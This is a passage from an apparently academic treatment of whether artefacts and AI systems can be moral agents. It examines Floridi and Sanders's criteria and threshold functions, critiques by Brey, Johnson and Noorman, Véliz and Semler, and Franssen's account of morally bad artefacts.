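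According to the *intentional objection*, a moral agent must mean or want to do what it does and be aware of doing it. Floridi calls intentional states "a nice but unnecessary condition". He thinks people should judge agents by what they can observe, because nobody has guaranteed access to another mind. In his view, whether an agent knows that it is playing the "moral game" matters only to the later question of whether it is responsible. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges conduct by its results, would still regard people as moral agents if they were zombies without feelings or intentions.

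Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri reply that a mental state should not be ignored just because it is hard to know about. Nobody feels another person's pain directly, but pain still matters a great deal to moral judgement. Floridi's own theory supports them. He says that responsibility requires the right intentional states, and he thinks people are sometimes responsible, so he must think that people can sometimes find out what somebody intended. He therefore cannot leave intentions out of moral agency on the grounds that they are inaccessible.

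The *freedom objection* is that artificial agents aren't free. Floridi says they are free in the sense of being non-deterministic. He argues that they would have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and that they could have chosen differently because they have information about their surroundings and meet the three criteria. He hopes this avoids the long dispute about whether determinism rules out free will. But Menace could have acted differently only in the sense that a different bead could have come out of the box. A roulette wheel could also have stopped at another number, and nobody thinks the wheel chose. Floridi's three criteria don't explain what choosing involves, so he needs more than these to show that a program could have chosen otherwise.

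### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi thinks that only the *responsibility objection* has real strength. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent, and that nobody scolds an iPhone app. The objector infers that such things are not moral agents. Floridi takes the objector to mean that there is no point in identifying something as a moral agent unless people can hold it responsible. He thinks the objector's mistake is to assume that all moral evaluation consists of assigning responsibility, not to confuse identifying the source of a good or bad action with deciding whether that source deserves praise or blame.

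Floridi and Sanders separate *accountability* from *responsibility*. An agent is accountable for something if the thing is morally qualifiable and the agent is its source. To be responsible, the agent must also have the right intentional states, so it can be accountable without being responsible.

Other writers use "accountable" and "morally responsible" differently. Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009) treats the two as equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties moral responsibility to voluntary actions with outcomes that make praise or blame appropriate. When Floridi calls a program accountable, he means that the good or harm came from it and that it meets the three criteria, not that it owes anyone an explanation or compensation.

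Floridi supports the distinction between moral agency and moral responsibility with three examples. Parents morally evaluate what small children do, even though the children are too young to be responsible for it. Search-and-rescue dogs save lives, but to the dogs it is a game. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother, and Floridi calls him "a moral agent without responsibility".

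Oedipus is a weak example for this purpose. He is excused because he didn't know a particular fact, but he can still weigh reasons and answer for the other things he does. His story shows that a moral agent may not be responsible for a particular act, but Floridi needs an example of a moral agent that can never be responsible for anything. Small children are closer to this, but parents correct them partly so that they will become responsible. The dogs are the best example, because nobody expects a dog to grow into responsibility. Still, someone who thinks that moral agency takes more than causing good or harm will accept that people can identify a dog as the source of a rescue and still deny that the dog is a moral agent.

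Floridi has a practical reason for wanting the distinction. Teams write software, managers' decisions shape it, and developers build in ready-made components of uncertain quality. Other people maintain it for years, and some programs are generated by other programs. He considers it outdated to assume that at least one human will always be accountable for what software does. He argues that if an artificial agent can be the source of evil, people can stop searching for a responsible individual who may not exist.

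The list shows that it can be hard to trace harm to particular people, and that sometimes nobody is to blame. But Floridi agrees that the software isn't responsible either, so it can't take the blame instead. Relatives of someone killed by faulty software will want to know who should have tested it, and telling them that the program is accountable doesn't help. It might even lead an inquiry to stop too early. Floridi doesn't want that, and he ends his chapter by saying that the creators of artificial agents need to better understand their own responsibility.

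*Delegating and Distributing Morality* applies the wider notion of moral agency, together with Latour's work, to computer databases of personal data and the protection of children. It concludes that treating such databases as moral agents is not necessarily a problem, but it also raises the need for balance in what people delegate to them.

### A threshold for good and evil

Floridi and Sanders distinguish being a moral agent from being a morally good one. To decide whether an agent is good, they use a *threshold function*, which takes the values of the observables and returns a value. People agree beforehand on a maximum for that value, called the *tolerance*. Floridi and Sanders (2004) call an agent morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it.

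In an invented example, a hospital pump gives a patient a drug once an hour. It adjusts the amount to the patient's readings and revises its own dosing rules as results come in. A pump that visibly followed a fixed program would not be adaptable, so it would not be an agent. The hospital's pharmacists have set a limit of 5 ml an hour. Over 1,000 hours, the pump gives 999 doses within the limit and one of 6 ml.

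If the threshold function returns the size of each hourly dose, the tolerance is 5. The 6 ml dose exceeds it, so one action violates the threshold and the pump is morally evil, even though 99.9 per cent of the doses were within the limit. A pump that exceeded the limit every hour would also be morally evil.

Floridi later thought that a standard of this kind could be too strict. In 2001, he and Sanders had counted a spam filter's action as morally bad if it sorted any message wrongly. In his 2014 chapter, he suggests that allowing a fixed percentage of mistakes would be more realistic. The pharmacists could do the same and let up to 1 per cent of doses exceed 5 ml. Only 0.1 per cent of the pump's doses do, so it would then be morally good, with the same record. Raising the limit to 6 ml would also make it good.

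Floridi acknowledges that people set the tolerance using ethical judgement. In the example, the pharmacists must weigh the danger of an overdose against the danger of giving too little, and the moral content of the verdict comes from their decision. Nurses also work to limits that other people set, so this alone doesn't distinguish the pump from a nurse. But a nurse can question the limit when a patient is in agony, and somebody can ask her why if she exceeds it.

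The verdict also leaves out most of what an investigator would want to know. An extra millilitre may be harmless if it is salt water and fatal if it is a strong opioid. A doctor may have entered the wrong weight for the patient, a sensor may have jammed, or a manager may have ignored a warning from the manufacturer. The pump counts as equally "evil" in all these cases. If it gave no drug for six weeks, it would count as good because it never exceeded the maximum.

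A better threshold function would deal with that last problem. In Floridi's hospital example, a futuristic thermostat is good if and only if it keeps the patients' actual well-being within an agreed distance of their desired well-being. The pharmacists could likewise measure how far each dose is from the one the patient needs. But they would have to know what the patient needs and which differences matter, and they cannot learn this from the threshold function.

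A threshold cannot show whether the chosen standard is a moral one. Floridi describes, "with a little contrivance", a computer game that uses something like Menace as the player's opponent. He says the software behaves unethically if and only if it loses after it has had long enough to learn, because easy wins might make the game fail in the market. Most people would call that a poor product. Any test with a numerical score has a threshold between passing and failing, so calling failure "evil" requires some other reason to think that the test is a moral one.

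### Sanctions for artificial agents

Since people censure human agents who break moral rules, Floridi asks what the equivalent would be for programs. He proposes three steps of increasing severity: monitoring and modifying the program, which is ordinary maintenance; moving it to a disconnected part of the *infosphere*, his word for the whole environment of information; and deleting it without keeping a backup. He notes that anti-virus software already offers similar options for infected files, which it can repair, quarantine or delete.

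Floridi and Sanders go through the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional body for computing. They think that all of its sixteen guidelines for ethical behaviour make sense for artificial agents, except the duty to improve public understanding. They also suggest that agencies may one day be needed to police artificial agents.

These measures could be sensible even if the program isn't a moral agent. A hospital that disconnects the pump after the 6 ml dose has a good reason whether or not it accepts Floridi's definition. Floridi himself says that re-engineering an artificial agent no more punishes it than building higher banks punishes a river that floods. People can build those banks without thinking of the river as a moral agent.

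### What a designer can see

Several critics accept that people can describe a system at different levels, but deny that this makes software a moral agent. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, compare the user's view of a program with the designer's view. They consider programs controlled by tables, which a program may be able to modify fully, partly or not at all. If a program cannot modify its table, a designer can see that it differs from a human being, even if a user cannot. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They argue that the designer would keep strong moral responsibility even if the program could rewrite its whole table and met all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

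Floridi can accept most of this. He says that Menace is not an agent for somebody who can see the boxes and the rules. He can also agree that designers are responsible, since he claims only that the program is accountable. He disagrees with Grodzinsky and colleagues about which view should decide whether the program is a moral agent, and their case is strong. If a company published a spam filter's code, the filter would no longer be an agent for a user who read the code, though it would sort mail exactly as before. It is hard to see why the filter's moral standing should depend on who has read its code.

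The critics face a difficulty too. Floridi mentions the view, which he associates with followers of Hobbes, that science will eventually be able to model a human being as an automaton with known states and rules. Someone with a complete model of Jan would see fixed rules at work, as a designer does in a program, but few people would conclude that Jan had never been a moral agent. So if a program is not a moral agent, this cannot be merely because it follows rules when seen in full detail. The critics need to say what else Jan has, such as an understanding of what killing is, and that would bring back the mental states that Floridi left out.

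In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Lucas (2012) finds problems with all three criteria and with the examples meant to illustrate them. He denies that any level of abstraction is the natural one, and concludes that the level at which Floridi and Sanders compare H and W is "too artificial and too simple" to characterise morality.

Floridi's examples partly support this complaint. On his account, a device that changes colour with its surroundings is autonomous if the observer cannot see what it is responding to, and merely interactive if the observer can. The criterion therefore partly measures what the observer doesn't know. He also discusses SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure under it. SmartPaint is an agent to someone who can see the vibrations and the electrical changes but not how the paint works. If its warnings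 can save people from a collapsing bridge, it seems to be a moral agent as well.

The octopus raises a similar problem. Figà-Talamanca notes in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that about three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles, and that a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches something, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it bends. Figà-Talamanca argues that a tentacle meets all three criteria, but that its behaviour makes sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. He thinks the same is true of AI systems and the people who use them. Floridi could reply that a tentacle is an agent at some level, just as a company and its employees are all agents. That reply would be consistent, but it would make so many things agents that he would need to give much more support for the step from "agent" to "moral agent".

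The most recent of these critics, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, report Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller's objection that if something can be a moral agent at one level and not at another, its moral agency depends on how somebody chooses to describe it. Johnson and Miller think that morality already has its own level, with its own concepts, so nobody can admit new moral agents just by moving to another level. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add that Floridi slips from "this system is a moral agent at a certain level" to "this system really is a moral agent". Describing a self-driving car as making decisions may be useful, but it doesn't give the car a mind.

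Floridi's 2014 chapter answers the charge of relativism, though it doesn't name these critics. He says that stating one's level allows "pluralism without endorsing relativism", because people can compare levels. They can rank them by how informative and coherent the resulting descriptions are, how much they explain, and how well they fit the data.

This answers the complaint that anything goes, but it may not support his conclusion. By these standards, the designer's description of Menace seems better than the spectator's because it explains why the play improves, yet under that description Menace is not an agent. Floridi could reply that more detail doesn't always explain more. The designer of a large program that has learned from data might read every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer, while a user's simpler description predicted the answer well. That would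 be a good reason to use the user's description, but Floridi would still have to show that the best level for predicting a program is also the right level for deciding whether it is a moral agent.

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also suggest how a supporter might defend Floridi, by saying that all these objections assume the human-centred view he set out to reject. They reply that the link between action and mental states comes from analysing what an action is, not from a prejudice in favour of humans. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks Floridi has discovered what "moral agent" always meant. It is less effective against a proposal to change the meaning, though such a proposal has to be justified by its benefits.

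Floridi says that calling programs moral agents would make people less tempted to treat them as human and less inclined to insist that somebody must be responsible. It would also let people set standards for artificial agents without first settling whether those agents are responsible. But people could do all this if they instead called programs causes of harm that need regulating. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri take roughly this view. They accept that an algorithm can have an important moral role, for example by removing racial or religious discrimination from loan decisions, but they deny that this makes it a moral agent.

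### Agency without intelligence

Floridi has since applied the idea to generative AI. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he discusses ChatGPT and other language models and claims that "we have liberated agency from intelligence". The announcement of a later lecture, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes his similar view that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes without any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Floridi thinks this matters for how people design and regulate them. The claim in the announcement is about agency, whereas he and Sanders argued in 2004 for *moral* agency.

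The newer claim is easier to defend, because "agency" can mean little more than getting things done. Wong (2025) objects that much of the literature, including Floridi's 2023 paper, assumes that artificial systems can act and doesn't ask how. The objection is less fair to the 2004 argument, which gives criteria for being an agent, though anyone who thinks acting requires a mind will find those criteria insufficient.

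Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, doubts that ChatGPT learns and improves by itself. He describes it as a hugely expensive engineering exercise that companies constantly monitor and direct. If he is right, the company's staff produce some of the adaptability users see, just as Menace improved only because somebody kept adding and removing beads.

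## Whether causing good or harm is enough for moral agency

The simplest argument from effects to agency is that an artefact is a moral agent because it causes moral good or harm. Hardly anyone defends this version. Latour adds that the artefact must enforce a moral rule, Powers and Johnson that somebody must have directed it at something, and Floridi and Sanders that it must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. The simple version is still worth testing to find out how much the effects contribute by themselves.

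If causing good or harm were enough for moral agency, hurricanes and volcanoes would be moral agents, since they cause both on a scale that few artefacts can match. A hurricane may flood a town but bring rain that ends a drought inland, and a volcanic eruption may bury a village but leave ash that later makes good soil. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, uses hurricanes to make the point that something can have a moral impact on the world without any agency.

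Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, gives an example in which Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Whether Tommy did anything wrong depends on whether Tommy is a strong gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Marvin loses his house in every case, so the loss alone can't show whether Tommy did wrong.

Someone could keep the inference by accepting that hurricanes are moral agents. That is consistent, but "moral agent" would then mean only "thing whose effects matter", and people who wonder whether a landmine is a moral agent already know that its effects matter. A less drastic reply is that a hurricane causes harm but not *moral* harm. If moral harm is harm that matters morally, then drowning a town is surely an example. If it is harm that its cause is accountable for, then hurricanes cause none, but we would have to know whether a landmine is a moral agent before we could tell whether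 it causes any, and the argument was supposed to establish whether it is one.

Causing harm isn't necessary for doing wrong, either. A woman who stirs sugar into her husband's tea, believing the sugar is arsenic, harms nobody, but she does wrong by trying to murder him.

The storm example shows only that causing good or harm is not enough to make something a moral agent. Landmines might still be moral agents, but anyone who claims they are has to point to something about them besides the injuries they cause.

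### What the standard conception requires

In Brey's full statement of the standard conception, a moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, other people expect it to keep to moral standards, and it is responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences.

The first part depends on a distinction between acting and merely behaving. If John drinks milk because he fears that he is dehydrated and believes the milk will help, his fear and belief explain what he did. If somebody pushes John and he falls over, the push explains the fall and his beliefs play no part. Everything a storm does is mere behaviour, like the fall. A *moral* agent can also let moral considerations guide its actions. Brey's example is a person who finds a wallet, thinks about what to do, judges that it ought to go to the police and takes it there.

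Brey uses "expect" in the second part to mean demand, not predict. Forecasters may expect a hurricane to reach the coast by noon, but they don't think it has behaved badly if it turns out to sea. People make moral demands of one another even though they know that others often fail to meet them. Brey thinks responsibility follows from the first two parts: people are open to praise and blame for what they do because they are able to act morally and others rightly demand it of them.

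Near the end of his chapter, Brey suggests that intelligent programs could meet the second condition fairly easily, since people already expect designers not to make artefacts that produce unethical results. This inference seems hasty. A hotel guest who expects the lift not to drop is making a demand of the hotel and the manufacturer, not of the lift. On Brey's own explanation, the demand in the second condition rests on knowing that the other party is capable of moral action, so a program would have to meet the first condition before anyone could sensibly make that demand of it.

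This conception of moral agency requires certain abilities rather than membership of the human species. That answers a critic who suspects that philosophers based it on adult humans, so that artefacts were bound to fail. Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ who speaks English and gets on with people, although scientists can't work out what goes on inside TJ's body. The three parts of Brey's conception don't rule TJ out. People would have to find out whether TJ can tell right from wrong and act accordingly, which they couldn't learn from TJ's effects on the world.

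### Three senses of "agent"

Johnson and Noorman think that much of the disagreement about artefacts comes from confusing three meanings of "agent", which Johnson's refrigerator can illustrate. In the sense of *causal efficacy*, an agent is anything that makes a difference to what happens. The refrigerator qualifies because it lets Johnson eat food that would otherwise have spoiled. In the *acting for* sense, an agent performs tasks on somebody's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller, and the refrigerator arguably keeps the milk cold on Johnson's behalf. In the sense of *autonomy*, an agent can think, decide and intend, and act on its decisions. The refrigerator makes no decisions, so it is not an agent in this sense, though people sometimes call it autonomous because its thermostat works without the owner's help.

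Johnson and Noorman are willing to call artefacts moral agents in the first sense, meaning only that artefacts affect moral actions and outcomes. In this sense, the inference from causing good or harm to moral agency is valid, but its conclusion only repeats its premise, and it applies to hurricanes as well. Their point that artefacts have effects only in combination with people does distinguish a landmine from a hurricane, but the distinction relies on the people involved.

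Johnson and Noorman also allow the second sense. A hospital machine that keeps a patient breathing carries out a task with moral importance, so one might think of it as a moral agent. By the same reasoning, a landmine is an "immoral agent", because whoever laid it gave it the task of killing or maiming. They regard this as a useful metaphor. Computer scientists find it easier to design and explain some programs if they think of them as agents working for a user. The danger is that people forget it is a metaphor and assume the program has more in common with a human agent than it does.

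According to Johnson and Noorman, the most important difference is that people hand over responsibility along with a task when they delegate to other people, but not when they delegate to artefacts. A writer authorises a literary agent to find a publisher and negotiate a contract. The writer can't specify every move in advance, so the agent has to use her judgement. If she sells the book for a pittance, the writer can demand an explanation and blame her. If a clock's hands start running backwards, people think the clock is broken, not irresponsible, and anyone who wants to blame someone will blame its makers.

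Johnson and Noorman explain the difference partly by how much latitude people allow. They argue that people who delegate to an artefact set well-defined rules for it and tolerate variation only where they don't care about it. Nobody minds, for example, if a clock's hands are a few milliseconds out. This account fits clocks better than it fits some software. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* describes trading programs whose users set a few parameters and leave the program to do the rest. These users care which trades it makes because they stand to lose money. So people sometimes give an artefact latitude over things they care about a great deal.

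Johnson and Noorman's main claim still holds despite this, because the literary agent is responsible on account of her abilities, not her latitude. She can understand what her client wants, judge whether an offer is fair and explain why she accepted it. A gambler leaves a good deal to the roulette wheel, but that doesn't make the wheel responsible for the result. A trading program with very wide discretion might have none of the literary agent's abilities.

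Only the third sense matters for moral standing, which for Johnson and Noorman means having rights and bearing responsibility. They argue that it makes no sense to lay down moral rules for a being that cannot choose how to act. A thing does not gain moral standing by affecting events or by performing a task for somebody. Engineers call a machine "autonomous" when it runs without anyone's immediate control, but Johnson and Noorman insist that this has little to do with morality. Véliz agrees. She examines eight meanings of "autonomy" distinguished by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and finds that only governing oneself and responding to reasons bear on whether something is a moral agent. She classes Floridi and Sanders's criterion of autonomy under a different meaning, not needing other people's help, and observes that tornadoes don't need it either.

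Tollon accepts the first two senses of autonomy but would rather drop the term from the discussion. He thinks its moral sense raises the dispute about free will, so nobody could say whether machines have autonomy without first settling whether people do. Johnson and Noorman admit that philosophers are still trying to explain how human freedom is possible, so the worry is reasonable. But the literary agent differs from the clock however that dispute is settled. Even if earlier causes determine everything the agent does, her client can explain to her why a deal is unfair, and she may change her mind as a result, whereas explaining something to a clock can't change what it does.

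### Six cases and four criteria

The table below compares the conditions proposed in addition to causation by applying them to the same things. The trading program is an invented example. It revises its strategy as it gains or loses money, and its users can't see the code. The fourth column combines Floridi and Sanders's three criteria.

| Case | Makes a difference to what happens | Has a designed function | Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | Responds to moral reasons |
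|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pothole | Yes | No | No | No |
| Speed bump | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Landmine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Adaptive trading program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adult human | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Everything on the list passes the first test, so that test can't separate moral agents from the rest. The other three tests exclude the storm because each requires something besides causation. One requires that somebody made the thing for a purpose, another that it adapts, and the third that it can take moral reasons into account. A defender of one of these three has to show that the added feature makes something a moral agent, and can't do so by pointing to how much good or harm the thing causes.

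If moral agency required a designed function, speed bumps and landmines would qualify but adult humans would not, since nobody makes people to perform a function. Designed function therefore can't be a requirement for moral agency in general. Powers and Johnson can avoid this problem because they require intentionality, which people already have and speed bumps get from their designers. But then people and speed bumps qualify for such different reasons that it is unclear why the same term should apply to both.

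The storm seems to meet two of the three conditions in Floridi and Sanders's test. It is interactive, because a warm sea feeds a hurricane and the hurricane cools the sea. It also seems to be autonomous in their sense, because its winds can shift without an immediate outside cause. It fails the test because it isn't adaptable, since the same physical laws govern it throughout. Even this failure depends on what the observer knows. Someone who had watched many hurricanes but knew no physics might think that a hurricane changes its rules as it goes along, much as spectators think of Menace, the matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses.

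The trading program passes the test more easily, and its ability to adapt matters in practice because a regulator who examines it in March can't assume that it will trade the same way in June. It is less clear why adapting should make it a *moral* agent. Suppose the program learns that it makes more money by selling quickly in a falling market, and its sales then help to wipe out a pension fund's savings. Its learning explains why it sold, but gives no reason to think that it could have taken the pensioners into account.

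Véliz gives a real example of the same kind. For-profit colleges in the United States have used algorithms to find likely customers by searching the poorest postal codes for people who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans. A diploma from such a college helped them no more in the job market than not having gone to college. Unlike the algorithms, a person employed to compile these lists could have wondered whether it was right to prey on vulnerable people, and resigned.

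Floridi and Sanders would say that Véliz confuses identifying a moral agent with holding it responsible. She replies that the two can't be separated, because identifying a *moral* agent as the source of an action already implies that praise or blame would be appropriate. Her reply assumes the standard conception of moral agency, so it won't persuade someone who wants to change that conception. Still, Floridi and Sanders need to explain why they call a program a "moral" agent when nobody can praise it, blame it or reason with it.

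Only the adult human passes the last test. This is expected, since the test comes from the standard conception, but there is also an independent reason to care about it. A human trader who learns that a sale will ruin a pension fund can hold back, or go ahead and be responsible for the harm. Telling a trading program the same thing has no effect unless somebody changes its code or data.

Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. That is less obvious now that language models change their answers when a user argues with them. Semler accepts that such models can tell breaches of moral rules from breaches of mere convention because they have learned the statistical patterns, but denies that this makes them moral agents. The "No" for the trading program therefore applies only to that program. Whether every program would get the same answer depends on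 what responding to a reason involves.

### Changing the concept on purpose

Defenders of a wider concept have a better reply than any of these. They can admit that speed bumps and trading programs aren't moral agents in the traditional sense, and say they are proposing a new sense because it would be useful. Powers and Johnson's "practical reasons" are of this kind, and Brey quotes Keulartz and colleagues, who call artefacts possible moral agents "not for ontological reasons, but for pragmatist ones". Counterexamples do little to undermine such a proposal. Similarly, the fact that people had always counted Pluto as a planet was no objection to astronomers adopting a definition that excluded it.

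Brey accepts that concepts should be judged by their usefulness. Following Wittgenstein and Peirce, he thinks people use concepts to pick out the aspects of things that matter to them, not to record what things are in themselves. He therefore weighs what a revised concept highlights against what it obscures.

The wider concept of moral agency is useful because it makes people notice artefacts. It also highlights a real similarity between people and devices, since both rely on other people and things when they enforce a rule.

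Against this view, Brey points to the difference between an action and an event. When people ask why somebody did something, they usually want to know the person's reasons, and the answer affects whether they are angry, grateful or sympathetic. When they ask why a bridge fell, they want to know what caused it. Brey thinks people will lose sight of this difference if "agent" covers both a saboteur and a bridge.

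Brey rejects the reply that people could use the wide concept and still remember that human agents deliberate and are responsible. He argues that once the concept no longer includes these features, they won't come to mind when people use it, and will gradually become less central to their thinking. He offers no evidence for this psychological prediction. People often use broad words without confusion. Chemists call bleach an oxidising agent, for example, and this is unlikely to have made anyone forget that bleach has no intentions.

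The risk is greater with "moral agent", because people use the term to decide who has to answer for something. Semler warns that philosophers and engineers who use the same words for different things will likely misunderstand each other, and that people will likely credit machines with abilities nobody has shown them to have. Semler also thinks that anyone who revises the concept must explain why it needs revising and justify the particular revision, and finds that existing proposals often do neither. For instance, it isn't clear why people and speed bumps should lie on a single scale of moral agency, or why better technology should move artefacts along it.

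The storm example is relevant here too, although it can't refute a proposal. If the new concept is meant to draw attention to causes of harm that people ought to reduce, then it includes hurricanes, but coastal engineers have long reduced the harm from hurricanes without calling hurricanes agents. If it is meant to draw attention to designers' choices, there is a good reason to leave hurricanes out, since nobody designs them. But then the concept is about the designers, who were already moral agents under the old definition.

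Brey admits that the standard conception has had a drawback, because the people who held it have tended to treat artefacts as neutral instruments. But what people build can matter even if only people deliberate and answer for their actions. Brey keeps the standard conception and offers the separate term "moral factor" for anything that helps to bring about a moral outcome.

### Whether a moral agent has to be conscious

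Even if moral agents must respond to moral reasons, philosophers disagree about whether doing so requires consciousness. Himma thinks it does. He starts from the idea that agents perform acts, as a dog does but a tree growing leaves does not. He thinks a *moral* agent must also be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him so angry that he can't help what he does, the man hasn't freely chosen it. Knowing right from wrong includes having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant and applying it correctly in clear cases.

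Himma acknowledges that neither capacity is explicitly defined in terms of consciousness, but he finds it reasonable to think that both require it. He adds that it is rational to praise or punish only beings that can feel things like pride and shame. By itself, this second argument shows at most that praising or punishing an unfeeling being would be pointless, and such a being might still do wrong. The argument is stronger if "moral agent" is defined as Himma defines it, since his definition includes being accountable.

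Véliz argues for a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. In the philosophy of mind, a *zombie* is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in exactly the same way, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the vulnerable and sometimes betray its friends, all without feeling any pleasure or guilt. Véliz thinks we can imagine such a creature but can't coherently imagine it as a moral agent. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it is hurting her. The zombie moves, but because it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved *for the reason* the woman gave. Véliz also thinks a being with no feelings can't value anything, and that its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps weighted by number.

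One difficulty is that the zombie behaves just as a good person would. Véliz answers a version of this objection by saying that programmers can only give an algorithm substitutes for moral reasons. An algorithm instructed never to make anyone cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and however many exceptions the programmers added, it would eventually meet a case they had not foreseen. This is a reasonable worry about algorithms that follow rules, but it doesn't apply to the zombie, which by definition does what a good person would do even in those cases.

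Semler defends the opposite view in the thesis and in a journal article. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) defines a moral agent as, roughly, something that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible, so the argument doesn't depend on lowering the standard as Floridi and Sanders do. The argument concerns only *phenomenal* consciousness, the felt quality of experiences such as pain. Semler assumes that a moral agent needs *access* consciousness, which a zombie would have. Access consciousness means that information in one part of the mind is available for use in others, such as memory and reasoning.

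Semler names four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that each is possible without feeling:

- *Intentional action* requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and the belief leads her to take her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it feels like to have it.
- *Moral concepts* require an ability to apply ideas such as wrongness appropriately, in sophisticated ways. Someone who has never lost anybody can still have the concept of grief.
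- *Responsiveness to moral reasons* requires noticing what is morally relevant, counting it for or against an action, and changing course if necessary. If Aleks sees that the quick way home would injure a bystander, he must treat this as a reason to go the long way round.
- *Moral understanding* requires grasping why something is wrong and using that knowledge in unfamiliar cases, as well as knowing that it is wrong.

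The dispute is sharpest over the fourth. Semler argues that people often understand the moral importance of experiences they haven't had. A person who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters, and a man can understand the moral significance of what women go through at work. But Véliz already allows that a person who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour. She requires only some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, which everybody in Semler's examples has. The examples therefore don't show whether a being that had never felt anything could understand why pain matters.

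Semler also argues that people test whether somebody understands a moral matter by asking for explanations and trying out new cases, as a teacher does with a pupil, and not by checking for feelings. People do test understanding this way, but doctors also find out about pain by asking questions and watching how patients behave, and pain is not the same thing as answering questions or wincing. Véliz relies heavily on the intuition that an unfeeling being only acts as if it understands morality, but she has not identified anything that such a being would be unable to explain or decide.

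Both sides cite psychopaths. Véliz treats them as evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency, because they can discuss moral arguments but can't appreciate morality without guilt and sympathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. If they aren't moral agents, the reason may be their other difficulties in governing themselves rationally rather than their lack of feeling. The example is therefore weak evidence for either side until psychologists can tell these explanations apart.

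This disagreement makes no difference to speed bumps and landmines, which have none of Semler's four capacities, but it could matter for computers. If Véliz and Himma are right, a program must be conscious to be a moral agent, however well it reasons, whereas Semler's view allows for unconscious moral agents. Semler nevertheless argued in the thesis that no existing system was a moral agent. According to Semler, the language models and other learning systems of the time had no beliefs, desires or intentions, so they did not act intentionally, and they also lacked moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons.

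AI systems have improved a great deal since Semler finished the thesis in January 2025. Some of that progress could be evidence of moral understanding on Semler's view, which tests for it by what a system can explain and how it handles new cases. But to be a moral agent, a system that passed those tests would also need beliefs and intentions of its own, and philosophers disagree about what would show that it had them.

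## Whether an artefact itself can be morally good or bad

Even if no machine is a moral agent, some machines might still be morally bad. People call instruments of torture evil without supposing that the instruments decided anything. Maarten Franssen, in his chapter of the Kroes and Verbeek volume, argues that these people can be right, whereas on the traditional view they are making a category mistake or talking loosely about whoever built the instruments. He assumes that only intentional beings act, and that normal adult people are the only beings known to be fully intentional, so his argument doesn't require the machine to be an agent.

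If he is right, defenders of moral status for artefacts could use his view to argue that an evil machine must be open to blame, or that a good one must matter for its own sake.

### Poor drills and evil machines

Judging how well an artefact works is different from judging it morally. A drill that overheats and wanders off its mark is a poor drill, but nobody thinks it is morally bad. Franssen's favourite example of a morally bad artefact is the machine in Franz Kafka's story "In the Penal Colony", which cuts an account of a convict's misdeeds into his skin. The machine is a very good instrument of torture, and that makes it more evil, so an engineer who made it work better would make it morally worse.

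Calling a saw good also differs grammatically from calling a machine evil. A good saw is good only as a saw, and it may be a bad knife, so it doesn't follow that it is a saw and also good. But people do want to say that Kafka's machine is an instrument of torture and also evil.

Franssen explains the second judgement using the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's account of value, which is based on reasons. A reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something. On the narrow version of the account, a thing is good if its properties give people reasons to bring it about, and bad if they give reasons against doing so. The broad version, which Thomas Scanlon also defends, includes attitudes. On this version, a thing is good if its properties give reasons to admire, protect or otherwise favour it, and bad if they give reasons to despise, avoid or oppose it.

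To call a knife good is to say that its sharpness gives somebody who needs to cut bread a reason to use it. Goodness is therefore not a further property of the knife, like its weight or sharpness. Franssen thinks this makes usefulness an odd, almost deficient sort of value. Using a knife is neither a positive nor a negative response to it, and someone can use one without caring whether it exists. A morally bad artefact, by contrast, must give people a reason that concerns the artefact itself, such as a reason not to have it in the world.

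Franssen admits that the account may be circular, since it explains "good" by positive attitudes and then has to say what makes an attitude positive. The account also doesn't determine which things are bad. But it clarifies that someone who calls a machine evil has to give a reason against the machine that goes beyond a reason against using it on a particular occasion.

He limits the question to kinds of artefact, so if Kafka's machine is bad, every copy of it is bad too. He does this because a single object can matter for reasons unconnected with what it is. In 1940 Hitler insisted that the French army surrender in the railway carriage where Germany had signed the 1918 armistice. That carriage meant a great deal to both nations, but its importance to them has no bearing on the moral value of railway carriages in general.

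### From side-effects to design

Georg Henrik von Wright addressed this in one sentence of a 1963 book on the varieties of goodness: "An artefact is bad if it has detrimental side-effects." Franssen finds this unclear because von Wright didn't say whether one harmful use is enough, how soon the harm must follow, or whether anybody must have been able to foresee it. If every use must do serious damage, perhaps only nuclear weapons count as bad, because of their fallout. Even they might not if someone used one to destroy a comet heading for the earth.

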